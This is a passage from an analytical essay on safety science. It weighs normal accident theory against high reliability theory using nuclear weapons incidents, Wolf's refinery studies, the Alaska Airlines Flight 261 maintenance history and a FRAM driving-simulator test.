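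The number of failures is also open to interpretation. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, notes that several things would have to go wrong to cause an accidental launch or nuclear explosion. In most past incidents only one or two did, so many of them posed no serious risk by themselves. But the group also notes that failures are routine and that each one leaves fewer working safeguards. A study from Johns Hopkins APL, an American research laboratory, describes the optimistic view of 1962, in which the close calls were either manageable or so unlikely to lead to war that they didn't matter much.

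Sagan's own verdict partly supports both sides. In a passage quoted in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he writes that the military did its job "with less success than we knew" but with more than anyone should reasonably have expected. If he is right that it did better than could reasonably be expected, luck may not be the whole explanation.

Engineering is probably part of the explanation too. Blair (2014), discussing the journalist Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, cites a document that lists at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, including 32 serious accidents. None of the weapons detonated at full scale, and Blair gives safety engineers some of the credit. In *On the Brink*, a review of the same book for The American Scholar, Sagan describes how engineers at Sandia National Laboratories designed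 new safety systems and gradually persuaded the Pentagon to adopt them. Senior Air Force officers and officials often resisted because they feared the systems would reduce military readiness.

This explanation is awkward for both schools. The engineers made nuclear weapons safer, whereas Perrow thought the weapons should be abandoned. They did so against the wishes of senior people in an organisation that was supposed to put safety first. Their remedy was easier to act on than "abandon nuclear weapons" or "build a culture of reliability" because it was a specific device, with known people who could install it and a property that engineers could test by dropping or heating it.

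The Air Force's resistance also illustrates a complaint from Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015), who think the two schools failed to address each other's arguments because they did not define key concepts, including the difference between reliability and safety. Political leaders wanted nuclear weapons that would always work when ordered (reliability) and never go off otherwise (safety). But a device that blocks an accidental detonation might also block an intended one. Evidence that an organisation performs its task reliably therefore does not by itself show that it is safe.

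Sagan was the first to present the two bodies of work as contradictory. La Porte replied in 1994 that his group was following up Perrow's work, not competing with it. Perrow disagreed, and he also accused the group of getting too close to the people it studied to judge them objectively. The group's own writing gives La Porte some support. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, a study of aircraft carriers, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1998) grant that the idea of "normal" accidents appears to be well grounded in both experience and theory.

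The two positions are compatible if Perrow means that an accident will happen eventually and La Porte means that some organisations have avoided one so far. They conflict if Perrow means that good management makes little difference to how soon an accident happens. Settling that question requires considering accident rates.

### What eighty clean years can rule out

Silvast and Kelman's other reason for doubting that normal accident theory is falsifiable is that no past record, however clean, excludes a future accident. The arithmetic supports them. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate of r per year, the chance of at least one in T years is

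1 − e^(−rT)

For any r above zero, this approaches 1 as T grows, so the word "inevitable" alone means only that r is not exactly zero.

A safe record can test a claim that gives an accident rate. If accidents happen at a constant rate of r per year, the chance of getting through T years without one is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. A clean record of T years therefore rules out rates above about 3/T with 95% confidence. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, so if none has detonated accidentally, the record rules out rates above about 3.7% a year, or one accident every 27 years, at the same confidence level.

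Eighty years without an accidental nuclear detonation is only weak evidence that the accident rate is low. An optimist might expect one such detonation per 1,000 years and a pessimist one per 100 years. The chance of 80 years without one is 92% at the optimist's rate and 45% at the pessimist's. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now favour the optimist's by only about two to one. It would take about 300 years without a detonation to reject the pessimist's rate with 95% confidence.

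Even this relies on generous assumptions:

- The rate has stayed constant, although the number of weapons, their design and the way the military handles them have all changed.
- Accidents are independent of one another, although a crisis such as that of 1962 raises many risks at once.
- Everyone agreed beforehand on what counts as an accident.
- Everyone would know if one had happened. An accidental explosion over a city would be hard to hide, but UNIDIR's *A Limit to Safety* (2023) complains that nuclear-armed states disclose too little about their safety records for outsiders to assess the risk.

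An accidental nuclear war might leave nobody to do the calculation, so anyone who can do it will tend to find a clean record whatever the true rate was. This matters much less for a single detonation, which most people would survive.

We can do a similar calculation for the 32 serious accidents. If each had the same independent chance of causing a full-scale detonation, then because none did, we can reject only chances above about 9% per accident. An engineer would want a much lower chance than 9%.

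Researchers might learn more from near misses. Suppose a weapon has four safeguards, and each fails in one incident out of ten. If they fail independently, then in 1,000 incidents about 49 should involve exactly two failures and about four should involve exactly three. If investigators found 30 incidents with three failures, they would know that the safeguards tend to fail together, as the two O-rings did. The chance of losing all four would then probably be well above the one in 10,000 that independence implies. A follower of Perrow could predict that this excess will be larger in more complex systems, and could turn out to be wrong. To test this, researchers would need a full list of incidents, including minor ones, and secrecy makes that hard to get.

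Silvast and Kelman conclude that the theory does not appear to be falsifiable, but they would still teach it even if it is a truism. That is reasonable, because planners do sometimes treat a small risk as if it were zero. But the formula applies equally to simple, loosely coupled systems, so the truism gives no reason to abandon one technology and keep another. Only the comparative claim, that complex and tightly coupled systems have higher accident rates, could give such a reason.

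### Whether the risk can keep falling

The claim that an accident is inevitable also depends on the risk not shrinking towards zero. If the risk of an accident starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years, the chance that one ever happens is only about 13%. Perrow therefore has to claim that something stops the risk from falling indefinitely, and he thinks complexity and coupling do.

In the journal *Human Relations* in 2009, Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two schools, arguing that they only seem to disagree, because they look at accidents at different points in time. They added that both theories had a problem with falsifiability, which this reconciliation did not solve. Perrow saw little value in the reconciliation. According to their rejoinder, *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), he replied that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not an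 organisation follows high reliability practices, and that high reliability theory cannot explain them. He also maintained that complexity and coupling do not depend on how long a system has been operating, and suggested that the misuse of bureaucratic power could explain some accidents.

Perrow's point about time is hard to reconcile with his own encyclopedia entry. He writes there that many systems began as complex and tightly coupled, but that almost all of them became simpler or more loosely coupled. Air traffic control, for example, became less tightly coupled once technology made separation rules and narrow routes feasible. He even allows that people may in time find ways to make nuclear plants highly reliable.

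The two statements are consistent if he means that redesign changes these properties but time alone does not. On that reading, his theory predicts that at plants nobody redesigns, better training and management will reduce system accidents for a while, but the rate will then level off above zero. It would be evidence against Perrow if the rate kept falling for decades at many such plants, and evidence against the high reliability school if it levelled off early at plants with excellent management.

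Hopkins criticises both sides. In *Issues in safety science* (2014), he concludes that normal accident theory explains no real accident. In 1999 he had accepted that it applied to a very small category of accidents. His later conclusion is probably too harsh, because the accident at the well-managed Dresden 2 plant looks like a counterexample. He also finds it hard to see what high reliability theory gains from resilience engineering, a newer school that Hollnagel helped to found and that studies how organisations keep working under stress.

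His criticism of high reliability theory itself is harder to answer. He says it has proved impossible to identify real high reliability organisations with which to test or refine the theory. If researchers pick them by their clean records, an organisation that has a serious accident leaves the category, so it can never count against the theory. The Berkeley group partly answered this by defining them by their circumstances, as organisations from which society demands no failures. It never counted NASA as one. But the forces that handled nuclear weapons faced that demand as strictly as any aircraft carrier's crew did, and they had 32 serious accidents in 19 years.

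Haavik finds that the arguments between the two schools have barely changed. This may be partly because both sides chose to study organisations where the worst accidents are so rare that there are almost none to count. To make progress, researchers would need to study many similar sites that have accidents fairly often, and rate each site's complexity and coupling before looking at its accident record.

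## A statistical test of normal accident theory in oil refineries

Oil refineries suit a test of Perrow's theory better than nuclear weapons do, because there are many refineries, they handle similar materials, and their accidents are frequent enough to count. Frederick Wolf, of Pacific Lutheran University, studied refineries in a series of papers from 1999 onwards. In *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries*, Wolf (2001) noted that researchers had rarely tested the theory since 1984. To test it, researchers first needed a way to rate complexity and coupling that did not depend on the accident record.

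### Perrow's chart and its circularity

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow placed industries on a chart with interactive complexity on one axis and coupling on the other. He put nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft and space missions in the corner for complex, tightly coupled systems, where he expected system accidents. Dams and assembly lines are linear, meaning their parts affect one another in ways people expect, but only dams are tightly coupled.

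Perrow chose these positions by judgement, and he admitted in a note that he may have inferred an industry's position partly from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents. His example is air traffic control. If it causes few accidents, someone may assume that it can't be very complex or tightly coupled, and then look for evidence of that. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) quotes the note at length.

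Reasoning like this would make the theory circular. Suppose a teacher claims that lazy pupils fail exams, but decides which pupils are lazy by looking at their exam results. Any results would fit the claim, so they can't support it. Perrow wrote that "there is no way to avoid this possible circularity", because he had developed his scheme by examining the same systems. He said a real test would need more rigorous concepts and systems that he had not included.

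### Whether accident rates follow the chart

Leveson and colleagues object that accident rates don't follow Perrow's chart. Commercial aircraft are in the dangerous corner but have a very low accident rate, and Perrow himself writes that commercial flying is safer than being at home. Mining is fairly low on the coupling axis but has historically been very dangerous. Their manufacturing example is weaker. They say Perrow put manufacturing in the safest corner although refineries and chemical plants have many accidents, but his chart lists chemical plants separately, as complex and tightly coupled.

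They give two reasons for the mismatch. One is that Perrow compares industries with different hazards. He attributed the safety of bakeries to their linear interactions, but a bakery with a very complex production process still wouldn't explode like a chemical plant, because it contains far less energy and no toxic gas. The likelihood of an accident can be compared between two systems only if the accidents are of the same kind.

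The other reason is that designs vary within an industry. Leveson and colleagues suggest that Perrow overlooked this because he knew the American nuclear industry best, where one basic design had historically prevailed. But Perrow himself wrote in an encyclopedia entry that Canada's reactors are reportedly more forgiving than American ones, though far less efficient.

Leveson and colleagues conclude that air traffic control is safe because engineers deliberately made it loosely coupled. They divided the airspace into sectors that barely affect one another and limited what can happen when one controller hands an aircraft to the next. Aircraft keep far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake before it endangers anyone.

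This is a good argument against rating whole industries, but it supports Perrow's underlying idea, since the engineers improved safety by loosening the coupling. Leveson and colleagues accept this and say his basic argument about complexity seems obviously correct. Their own argument would also be circular if they called air traffic control loosely coupled because it is safe, which is the mistake in Perrow's note. They need a measure of coupling that doesn't depend on the accident record, such as how many seconds a controller has to correct a wrong instruction.

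Perrow can reply that he predicted only system accidents. According to his encyclopedia entry, the usual accidents in mining and manufacturing are component failures, so a high death rate in mines doesn't count against his theory.

The reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test. A researcher can count all accidents without much argument, but Perrow's prediction is only about system accidents. To count those, someone has to decide whether people could have anticipated each interaction, which Leveson and colleagues identify as the only difference between system accidents and the other kind under his definition. That person will already know what happened, which can bias the judgment. Researchers could reduce bias by giving the accident reports to judges who don't know how complex each plant is.

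### What Wolf measured

Wolf examined differences between individual refineries, which have similar hazards. This avoids two of the faults that Leveson and colleagues later found in Perrow's chart. His outcome measure was also fairly objective. He counted accidental releases of hazardous substances in reportable quantities, meaning amounts large enough that American law requires the company to notify the authorities, such as ten pounds of benzene within 24 hours.

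Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, examined 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997. He found a statistically significant relationship (p = 0.01) between releases from these refineries and resource availability, which is roughly how much a plant's managers have to spend. If the two were unrelated, a relationship at least this strong would appear in about one sample in a hundred.

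The paper's title also names interactive complexity as a predictor, but the p-value of 0.01 is for resource availability, which Wolf linked to coupling. He argued that tight coupling may result from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. For example, a company short of money might do without a spare pump or a storage tank between two stages, so a fault in the first stage would reach the second sooner.

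A p-value also doesn't measure how strong a relationship is. If Wolf's test was equivalent to a simple correlation, p = 0.01 with 70 refineries corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. Differences in resources would then account for only about 9% of the variation in releases between refineries, though that is enough to interest a regulator.

The support for complexity comes from an earlier paper by Wolf and Berniker. Perrow wrote that their 1999 study measured both complexity and coupling effectively, and that it supported and even extended his theory. He was not a neutral judge, but he had asked for this kind of test and would have been embarrassed if the results had contradicted his theory.

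### Size and age as rival explanations

A large refinery has more pumps, valves and joints than a small one, so it has more places to leak. It will probably also score higher on any measure of complexity. Suppose every processing unit averages one reportable release every five years, always because of a worn seal. A refinery with 10 units will average two releases a year, and one with 30 units will average six. A researcher who measures complexity by counting units will find that the more complex refinery has three times as many releases, even though no failures interacted.

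If releases came mainly from unexpected interactions between pairs of units, they should rise faster than the number of units. Ten units can form 45 pairs and 30 can form 435, so the larger refinery might have nearly ten times as many releases. In practice the difference would be smaller, because most pairs of units in a refinery have no connection. The test is therefore whether releases per unit rise with complexity. If they stay level, plant size is enough to explain the result.

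A plant's output is a poor measure of how many parts it has. Oil & Gas Journal's *Analysis Shows Process Industry Accident Losses Rising* describes how companies replaced several small units with one large one, so that a single compressor now does work that once took ten. A modern plant can therefore produce more with fewer parts. It may also be more tightly coupled, because when that compressor stops, there are no longer nine others still running.

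The effects of complexity are also hard to separate from those of age. Understanding Society's *Sources of technology failure* (2023) quotes Hopkins citing a study of American refineries, in which the largest and most complex plants were also the oldest. Their complexity had built up as people added, linked and replaced equipment over a period longer than any worker could remember. This fits Perrow's idea that operators cannot fully understand such plants. But old plants also have old pipes, and corrosion causes leaks in simple plants too. Researchers would have to compare old, complex refineries with old, simple ones, and they will find few simple ones if almost all old refineries are complex.

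### Whether money can stand in for coupling

Wolf's use of resources to represent coupling has some basis in Perrow's work. Perrow lists little slack in supplies, equipment and personnel among the signs of tight coupling, and slack costs money. But money also pays for maintenance, and ABS Group's *Factors that Impact Safety Performance* describes how an under-resourced refinery may postpone repairs, fall behind on inspections and keep obsolete equipment. A corroded pipe leaks whether or not there is a storage tank downstream, so poor refineries could have more releases even if all refineries were equally tightly coupled.

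A further study of 70 American refineries over the same five years makes the substitution harder to defend. *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety* controls for complexity and coupling and still finds a significant relationship between resource availability and releases. If resources mattered only because they loosen the coupling, controlling for coupling should have removed the relationship. Either the measure of coupling was poor or resources also affect releases in other ways. Wolf's later work favours the second explanation. *Profitability and Environmental Reliability* (Wolf, 2008) builds on a 1990 study by Rose, who found that richer airlines were safer, and attributes the link in the petroleum industry to managers' spending on repairs, maintenance, upgrades and new technology.

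The influence could also run the other way, since lost production and clean-up costs after a serious release may leave a refinery with less money. Researchers could partly deal with this by checking whether a refinery's resources in one year predict its releases in the next.

Wolf's explanation at least suggests practical steps, since an owner can fund maintenance and a regulator can check that it is up to date. But *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety* also reports that capital spending on health, environment and safety had no significant relationship with releases or injuries. Routine upkeep may matter more than special safety projects, or refineries with bad records may spend more on safety, which would hide any benefit. With only 70 refineries, the study would also miss a true correlation of 0.2 about 60% of the time.

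The same study found that resource availability predicted injury rates. This has little bearing on Perrow's theory, because most workplace injuries involve things like falls and cuts. On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. Bill Hoyle, a former investigations manager at the US Chemical Safety Board, says in Safety+Health's *A ‘significant and disturbing trend’* that the refinery had a very low injury rate while its process safety (its control of fires, explosions and toxic releases) was in a shambles.

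### Which parts of the theory became falsifiable

Once someone has measured complexity and coupling, the claim that more complex and tightly coupled refineries have more releases is falsifiable. The simplest refineries could have had as many releases per unit as the most complex ones, and Perrow would have had to explain why. This is an advance on the chart, and it weakens the objection that the theory's terms are too vague to test. Others can attempt such measurements too. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, set out to give the theory an engineering basis because critics had complained that it had no criteria for quantifying complexity.

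A single rating for each plant may still miss changes in complexity and coupling. SINTEF cites the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who argued that both vary with circumstances. When two jumbo jets collided at Tenerife in 1977, the airport was unusually crowded and visibility was poor, so the controllers faced a more complex and tightly coupled system than on an ordinary day. Refineries presumably vary in a similar way between steady running and start-up. A researcher could rate the two conditions separately, as long as the ratings came before the accident reports.

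Wolf's results are much weaker evidence about system accidents in particular. A reportable release can come from one leaking valve and may not even be an accident under Perrow's definition, which requires damage to more than one unit and a disruption of output. If one release in 20 came from an unexpected interaction, and complexity tripled the number of these, total releases would rise by only 10%, which would be hard to detect in a study of 70 refineries. A large difference in total releases would then have to come mostly from component failures, which Perrow considered preventable.

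A comparison of refineries also doesn't test the chart's ranking of different industries. It can't show, for example, that nuclear plants are more prone to system accidents than dams, because it includes neither.

Wolf's measurements do not support the claim that accidents are inevitable. Suppose complex refineries average four releases a year and simple ones average two. If better maintenance cut both rates by 90%, complex refineries would still have twice as many releases, but the comparison gives no reason to think the rates could not fall further. As the arithmetic of accident-free records showed for nuclear weapons, "inevitable" by itself rules out only a rate of exactly zero. After the Texas City explosion, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which included Leveson, began its report, "Process safety accidents can be prevented." Wolf's figures are compatible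 with both that statement and Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable.

Researchers could use data like Wolf's to test a more modest version of Perrow's pessimism, that complexity limits what good management can achieve. They would check whether complex refineries still had more releases per unit than simple ones when all were well funded and well maintained. If the difference disappeared, managers could apparently make up for complexity, as the high reliability school believes. If it persisted, owners would have a reason to simplify their plants as well as maintain them.

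## Alaska Airlines Flight 261 and the theory of drift into failure

Wolf compared refineries over a fixed period, whereas the safety researcher Sidney Dekker is more interested in how one organisation changes over time. In his 2011 book *Drift into Failure*, he argues that organisations slide towards disaster through many small decisions that each seem reasonable to the people making them. One of his examples is the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which other researchers have analysed with FRAM.

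### The worn nut

Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-83, crashed into the Pacific off California on 31 January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), attributes the crash to a worn nut in the tail. The nut and the long screw that turned inside it formed the jackscrew assembly. This assembly tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing on the tail that helps control whether the nose points up or down. The nut's threads had lost about 90% of their thickness when the rest sheared off, and the pilots lost control.

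Such nuts normally lose about 0.001 inch per 1,000 flight hours, but this one had lost an average of 0.012 inch per 1,000 hours since its last inspection in September 1997. The NTSB considered five explanations and rejected four: a new type of grease, a rough screw, grit and abnormal loads. The remaining explanation was too little grease. In laboratory tests, metal samples without grease wore about ten times as fast as greased ones. Investigators found no usable grease on the working part of the screw, and only dried residue in the passage through which mechanics should have pumped grease. The mechanic responsible for the last greasing, four months before the crash, thought the job took about an hour, whereas Boeing estimated 4.5 person-hours.

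The aircraft also had nothing to hold the stabilizer if the nut's threads failed. Some jackscrews outside aviation, including one on NASA's shuttle launch pads, have a second nut that carries no load until the first fails. The NTSB listed the lack of such a fail-safe as a contributing cause.

### Fifteen years of longer intervals

Mechanics checked the nut for wear by measuring the play between it and the screw, which was not supposed to exceed 0.040 inch. Alaska Airlines greased and checked its jackscrews much less often in 1996 than in 1985.

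| Date | Flight hours between greasings | Flight hours between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | About 6,400 |
| 1996 | About 2,550 | About 9,550 |
| April 2000, after the crash | 650 | 2,000 |

The designers originally specified greasing every 300 to 350 hours. The NTSB named both of the airline's longer intervals, and the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) approval of them, as contributing causes.

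Much of the increase in the wear-check interval came from Alaska flying its aircraft more hours each month, not from any decision about the jackscrew. The airline scheduled the check by the calendar, every 26 months from 1988 and every 30 months from 1996, with no limit on flight hours. At the 1988 rate of flying, the four extra months would have raised the interval from 6,400 flight hours to about 7,400, but it reached 9,550. The Flight 261 aircraft crashed about two months before its next check was due.

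The longer greasing interval was dangerous because it gave mechanics fewer chances to make up for a bad greasing. It did not wear out the nut by itself. The NTSB notes that almost all of Alaska's MD-80s (the family that includes the MD-83) followed the same schedule without excessive wear, so a proper greasing evidently lasted long enough. If mechanics botched one greasing in ten, independently, a screw greased at the 1987 interval of 500 hours would go about 5,000 hours without fresh grease only after nine botched greasings in a row, which has a probability of one in a billion. At 2,550 hours, one botched greasing would be enough, and the probability is one in ten. The real difference was probably smaller, because a blocked passage or a badly trained mechanic can spoil several greasings in a row.

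### How reasonable the steps were

Dekker's account fits the decisions of 1996 and 1997 well. In 1996 the manufacturer issued new guidance allowing 3,600 hours between greasings, so Alaska's new interval of 2,550 hours looked cautious. The panel behind the guidance had not considered the earlier recommendation of 600 to 900 hours, and nobody had consulted Boeing's design engineers. Before lengthening the interval between its major checks, Alaska reviewed the records of five aircraft from a fleet of about 40 and found that it should do two greasing tasks more often, neither of them on the jackscrew. According to The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000), the airline attributed its longer greasing interval to "demonstrated reliability".

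In September 1997, over two years before the aircraft crashed, a mechanic measured the play in its jackscrew and got 0.040 inch, exactly the limit. His colleagues planned to replace the nut. Three days later another shift measured the play again, got 0.033 inch five times, and cancelled the replacement. The lead mechanic told investigators that even the first reading had been within the limit, so nobody should have reported a defect.

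The earlier steps are harder to defend. Alaska shortened the greasing interval to 500 hours in 1987, then doubled it in 1988. From then until 1996, its interval exceeded the manufacturer's recommendation. In September 1991 the manufacturer sent airlines a letter repeating its advice to grease every 600 hours, and Alaska's maintenance department received a copy. The airline was greasing every 1,200 hours at the time, and three years later it moved to 1,600. The steps were fewer and larger than the word "drift" suggests, and some went against the manufacturer's written advice.

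### Whether an accident has one true story

In *The complexity of failure*, Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr (2011) don't mention Flight 261 but criticise more broadly what they call Newtonian analysis, in which investigators look for a broken part, assume that a large effect must have a large cause, and reason backwards to the one true account of what happened. They call a jet airliner complicated rather than complex, because people can take it apart and understand it. They say it becomes complex in service, where tired crews, uneven training and different national cultures affect one another in ways that no engineering specification covers.

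Dekker and colleagues argue that nobody can recover a single true story of a failure in a complex system, for several reasons. The system changes after the accident, so investigators never examine the one that failed. People act on unwritten routines and passing remarks that leave no record. Any description leaves out most of the system, and what an investigator includes depends on their background and purposes. Dekker and colleagues deny that this makes all accounts equally good, but they also say there is no procedure for deciding which one is correct.

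The NTSB had such a procedure for at least part of the accident. If the new grease had caused the wear, other Alaska aircraft that used it should have shown rapid wear too, and almost none did, so the explanation was wrong whatever the investigator's purposes. The argument is more convincing about why Alaska lengthened the intervals, because cost, habit, the manufacturer's guidance and a good record could all have contributed, and no laboratory test can separate them.

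### The cases that nobody investigates

The most serious objection to the theory of drift is that people look for drift only after a disaster. In July 1999, mechanics at Delta Air Lines measured 0.075 inch of play in the jackscrew assembly of an MD-88, nearly twice the limit, and replaced the assembly. When the NTSB later asked about it, Delta had no further maintenance history. If the aircraft had crashed, investigators would have reconstructed years of decisions about the assembly, and someone might well have called them drift.

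An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose 200 airlines operate similar aircraft for ten years, and some of them lengthen their maintenance intervals.

| | Crash | No crash | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthened intervals | 4 | 156 | 2.5% |
| Did not lengthen them | 1 | 39 | 2.5% |

In the table, airlines that lengthened their intervals were no more likely to crash than those that didn't. Four of the five crashes followed longer intervals because most airlines had lengthened them. Accident investigators see only the "Crash" column, so they could mistake this for strong evidence against longer intervals. If the numbers in the "No crash" column were 96 and 99 instead, airlines with longer intervals would have four times the risk, 4% instead of 1%, but investigators would see the same five crashes. Testing the theory therefore requires all four cells.

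A test of the theory also needs a definition of drift fixed in advance. Otherwise, if an airline crashed without lengthening its maintenance intervals, a proponent of the theory could look for changes in staffing, training or budgets instead. Every airline changes something in 15 years, so no crash would ever count as having happened without drift. The Berkeley researchers had the opposite problem because they studied organisations chosen for their good records.

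Dekker and colleagues themselves warn that knowing the outcome can make an earlier decision seem to have led inevitably to it, and that picking out the important events creates a story instead of uncovering one. Both warnings apply to an account of Flight 261 that lists the lengthening maintenance intervals and ends with the crash.

The NTSB gathered some evidence about aircraft that had not crashed. It surveyed the 13 American airlines with at least ten aircraft of the related types. Alaska went longest between greasings of its MD-80s, but another airline went longer between wear checks (10,500 hours). Every airline that flew the newer MD-90 and 717 greased the jackscrews on those aircraft only every 3,600 hours, and the NTSB reports no similar crash among them. The survey shows that long intervals were common, but not that they were safe, because such crashes are so rare that 13 airlines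 could easily avoid one by luck.

### What the critics say and what the theory can answer

Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, criticises a wider group of ideas that he calls the "new view" of safety. It includes Dekker's Safety Differently and Hollnagel's Safety-II, which studies why work usually goes well. Cooper argues that their main claims are untested, that no peer-reviewed evidence shows whether they reduce accidents, and that they offer no new practical methods. Advocates he quotes describe Safety-II as a new perspective and Safety Differently as "more of a mental model" than a tool. Cooper replies that people use mental models to make predictions, so this one should yield testable hypotheses.

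Cooper's complaint about evidence is fair, and it also applies to the 2011 paper, which says richer accounts could improve safety but doesn't test whether they do. His complaint about methods is overstated, since he describes FRAM as the method Safety-II uses. A lack of evidence that an approach works also doesn't show that it fails. Cooper calls his article a position paper, and it should carry about as much weight as one.

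Hopkins criticizes Dekker's later book *Safety Differently* in the same 2023 essay in which he defends Reason against Leveson. Dekker claims in the book that older accident models inherit Newton's assumption that every effect has an equal cause. Hopkins replies that Newton's third law is about forces. Nothing in Newton's physics rules out killing someone with the small force it takes to pull a trigger.

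Dekker also doubts the value of looking back at accidents, because the past does not fully determine the future. Hopkins answers that investigators need only find but-for causes that someone could have changed, not predict the future. He accepts that hindsight is a source of bias in assigning blame, but considers it a virtue in prevention because it reveals what the people involved could not see.

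Hopkins is right about Newton and about but-for causes. He worries too little about hindsight, because an airline with a limited budget also has to know how often a condition leads to trouble, and it cannot learn that from one crash. The 2011 paper came before both critics, but it partly answers Hopkins with the point that choosing among causes always depends on the investigator's purpose. Hopkins largely agrees, since he recommends concentrating on the but-for causes that someone can control, which is a choice based on purpose. His disagreement with the paper about how to select causes is therefore smaller than the tone of the essay suggests.

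### What each account told people to do

In 2001 the NTSB asked the FAA to have Boeing rewrite the greasing procedure, revise the wear check, and test the new check against actual wear. It also wanted special training for the mechanics who did these jobs. All of these recommendations could be put into practice. The FAA agreed to the changes to both procedures but refused the training, saying existing rules were sufficient. In its final report the NTSB also advised pilots whose stabilizer controls fail to follow the checklist, not to improvise, and to land at the nearest suitable airport.

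The NTSB was less definite about the design. According to The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002), its members argued fiercely but did not ask the FAA to order a redesign. They asked the FAA to look for ways to eliminate the catastrophic flaw and to require a fail-safe "if practical", which left the FAA to decide whether a fail-safe was practical.

In their 2011 paper, Dekker and colleagues advise investigators to gather as much information as possible, collect differing accounts, think through the consequences of their recommendations and stay ready to revise their conclusions. This is sensible, but an airline can't use it to decide how often to lubricate a jackscrew.

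The idea of drift does suggest one definite rule, that every proposed maintenance interval be compared with the original one as well as the current one. Alaska could lengthen the interval between periodic checks by up to 10% of its current length without FAA approval. Eight 10% increases would more than double the interval, though no single increase would look large. A regulator could guard against this by requiring a new engineering review whenever an interval reached, say, twice its original length.

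### Turning drift into a warning sign

The ratio of the current maintenance interval to the original one is easy to measure before an accident. For greasing at Alaska, it had risen to between seven and nine by 1996. But airlines that greased their MD-90s and 717s every 3,600 hours would have had an even higher ratio measured against the same original interval, so a warning based on this ratio alone would have flagged many aircraft that never crashed.

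A better warning sign would combine the interval between checks with the measured wear. In September 1997 the lower reading on the accident aircraft was 0.033 inch. At the normal rate of wear, another 9,550 hours would have brought it to about 0.043 inch, over the limit, while the 1985 interval of 5,000 hours would have brought it to only 0.038 inch. Mechanics could have done this calculation at the time, and it would have given them reason to replace the nut or check it again sooner.

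The calculation depends on a good measurement, and the wear check was not very reliable. When the NTSB compared successive readings from the same aircraft, the correlations were only 0.55 and 0.42, although the nuts should hardly have changed between readings. Tools Alaska had made itself sometimes gave readings up to 0.005 inch too low.

Researchers could still test whether longer maintenance intervals are dangerous by counting worn nuts instead of crashes. Of 214 jackscrew assemblies that one repair firm received between 1996 and 1999, 13 had at least 0.045 inch of play. After the crash, airlines also had to report this measurement for their whole fleets, and the first round covered 1,388 aircraft. Researchers could check whether the airlines that had lengthened their intervals most also had the most wear, after allowing for the age and type of aircraft.

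An earlier survey gives a little reason to doubt that they would. In 1991 the manufacturer found that airlines greased their DC-9s every 1,329 hours on average and their MD-80s every 804 hours, yet the DC-9s wore slightly more slowly. The comparison is weak because these are averages for two different models, and both intervals are much shorter than Alaska's later one.

Dekker and colleagues accept that people in complex systems can estimate the probabilities of outcomes, though not predict them with certainty, so they have little reason to object to such a test in principle. If the airlines that had extended their intervals the most had no more worn nuts than the rest, longer intervals would be a poor warning sign, and the history of Flight 261 would be much weaker evidence for drift.

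## A test of functional resonance analysis on a driving manoeuvre

Flight 261 was one of the first accidents that researchers analysed with FRAM, Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method. An analysis that starts from a known crash can't show whether the method would have picked out the right combination of factors beforehand. In *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model*, Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler (2022) instead derived predictions from a FRAM model of a driver overtaking on a country road and tested them on 40 people in a driving simulator at the Technical University of Munich.

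### The four steps of a FRAM analysis

An analyst first lists the functions, the things people, machines or organisations must do for the work to succeed. In the diagram, each function is a hexagon with one corner for each of its six aspects.

| Aspect | What it describes | Example: pulling out to overtake |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function or what it works on | The driver's decision to overtake |
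| Output | What the function produces | The car is in the oncoming lane |
| Precondition | What must be true before it can start | The driver has checked the road behind |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up | Engine power, the driver's attention |
| Control | What guides or limits it | Traffic rules |
| Time | When it must happen | Before the gap in the traffic closes |

The analyst draws a line between two functions wherever the output of one supplies an aspect of the other besides its output. For example, checking the road behind is a function, and its output is a precondition for pulling out. FRAM users call checking the upstream function and pulling out the downstream function.

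In the second step, the analyst describes how each output can vary, usually in timing (too early, on time, too late or never) and precision (precise, acceptable or imprecise). The third step is to work out how variation upstream could spread downstream, and where it would grow or shrink. Any fixes come from the fourth step, in which the analyst recommends ways to monitor and manage the variation. However, *Framing the FRAM*, a 2020 literature review by Patriarca, Di Gravio, Hollnagel and colleagues, found that a fair share of published analyses stop after the third step.

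The finished diagram contains only potential connections. To describe a particular event or situation, the analyst selects the connections active under those conditions. FRAM users call the result an instantiation. Grabbe and colleagues argue that researchers can validate only an instantiation, not a FRAM model in general.

### Resonance without the metaphor

By resonance in FRAM, Hollnagel means that variation in several functions may now and then reinforce itself, so that the output of one function varies far more than usual. This differs from resonance in physics, where pushes at a particular frequency make a system swing more and more widely, because FRAM has no frequencies. Leveson complains that neither of the two books she examined defines FRAM's version formally, but the idea can still yield a testable claim.

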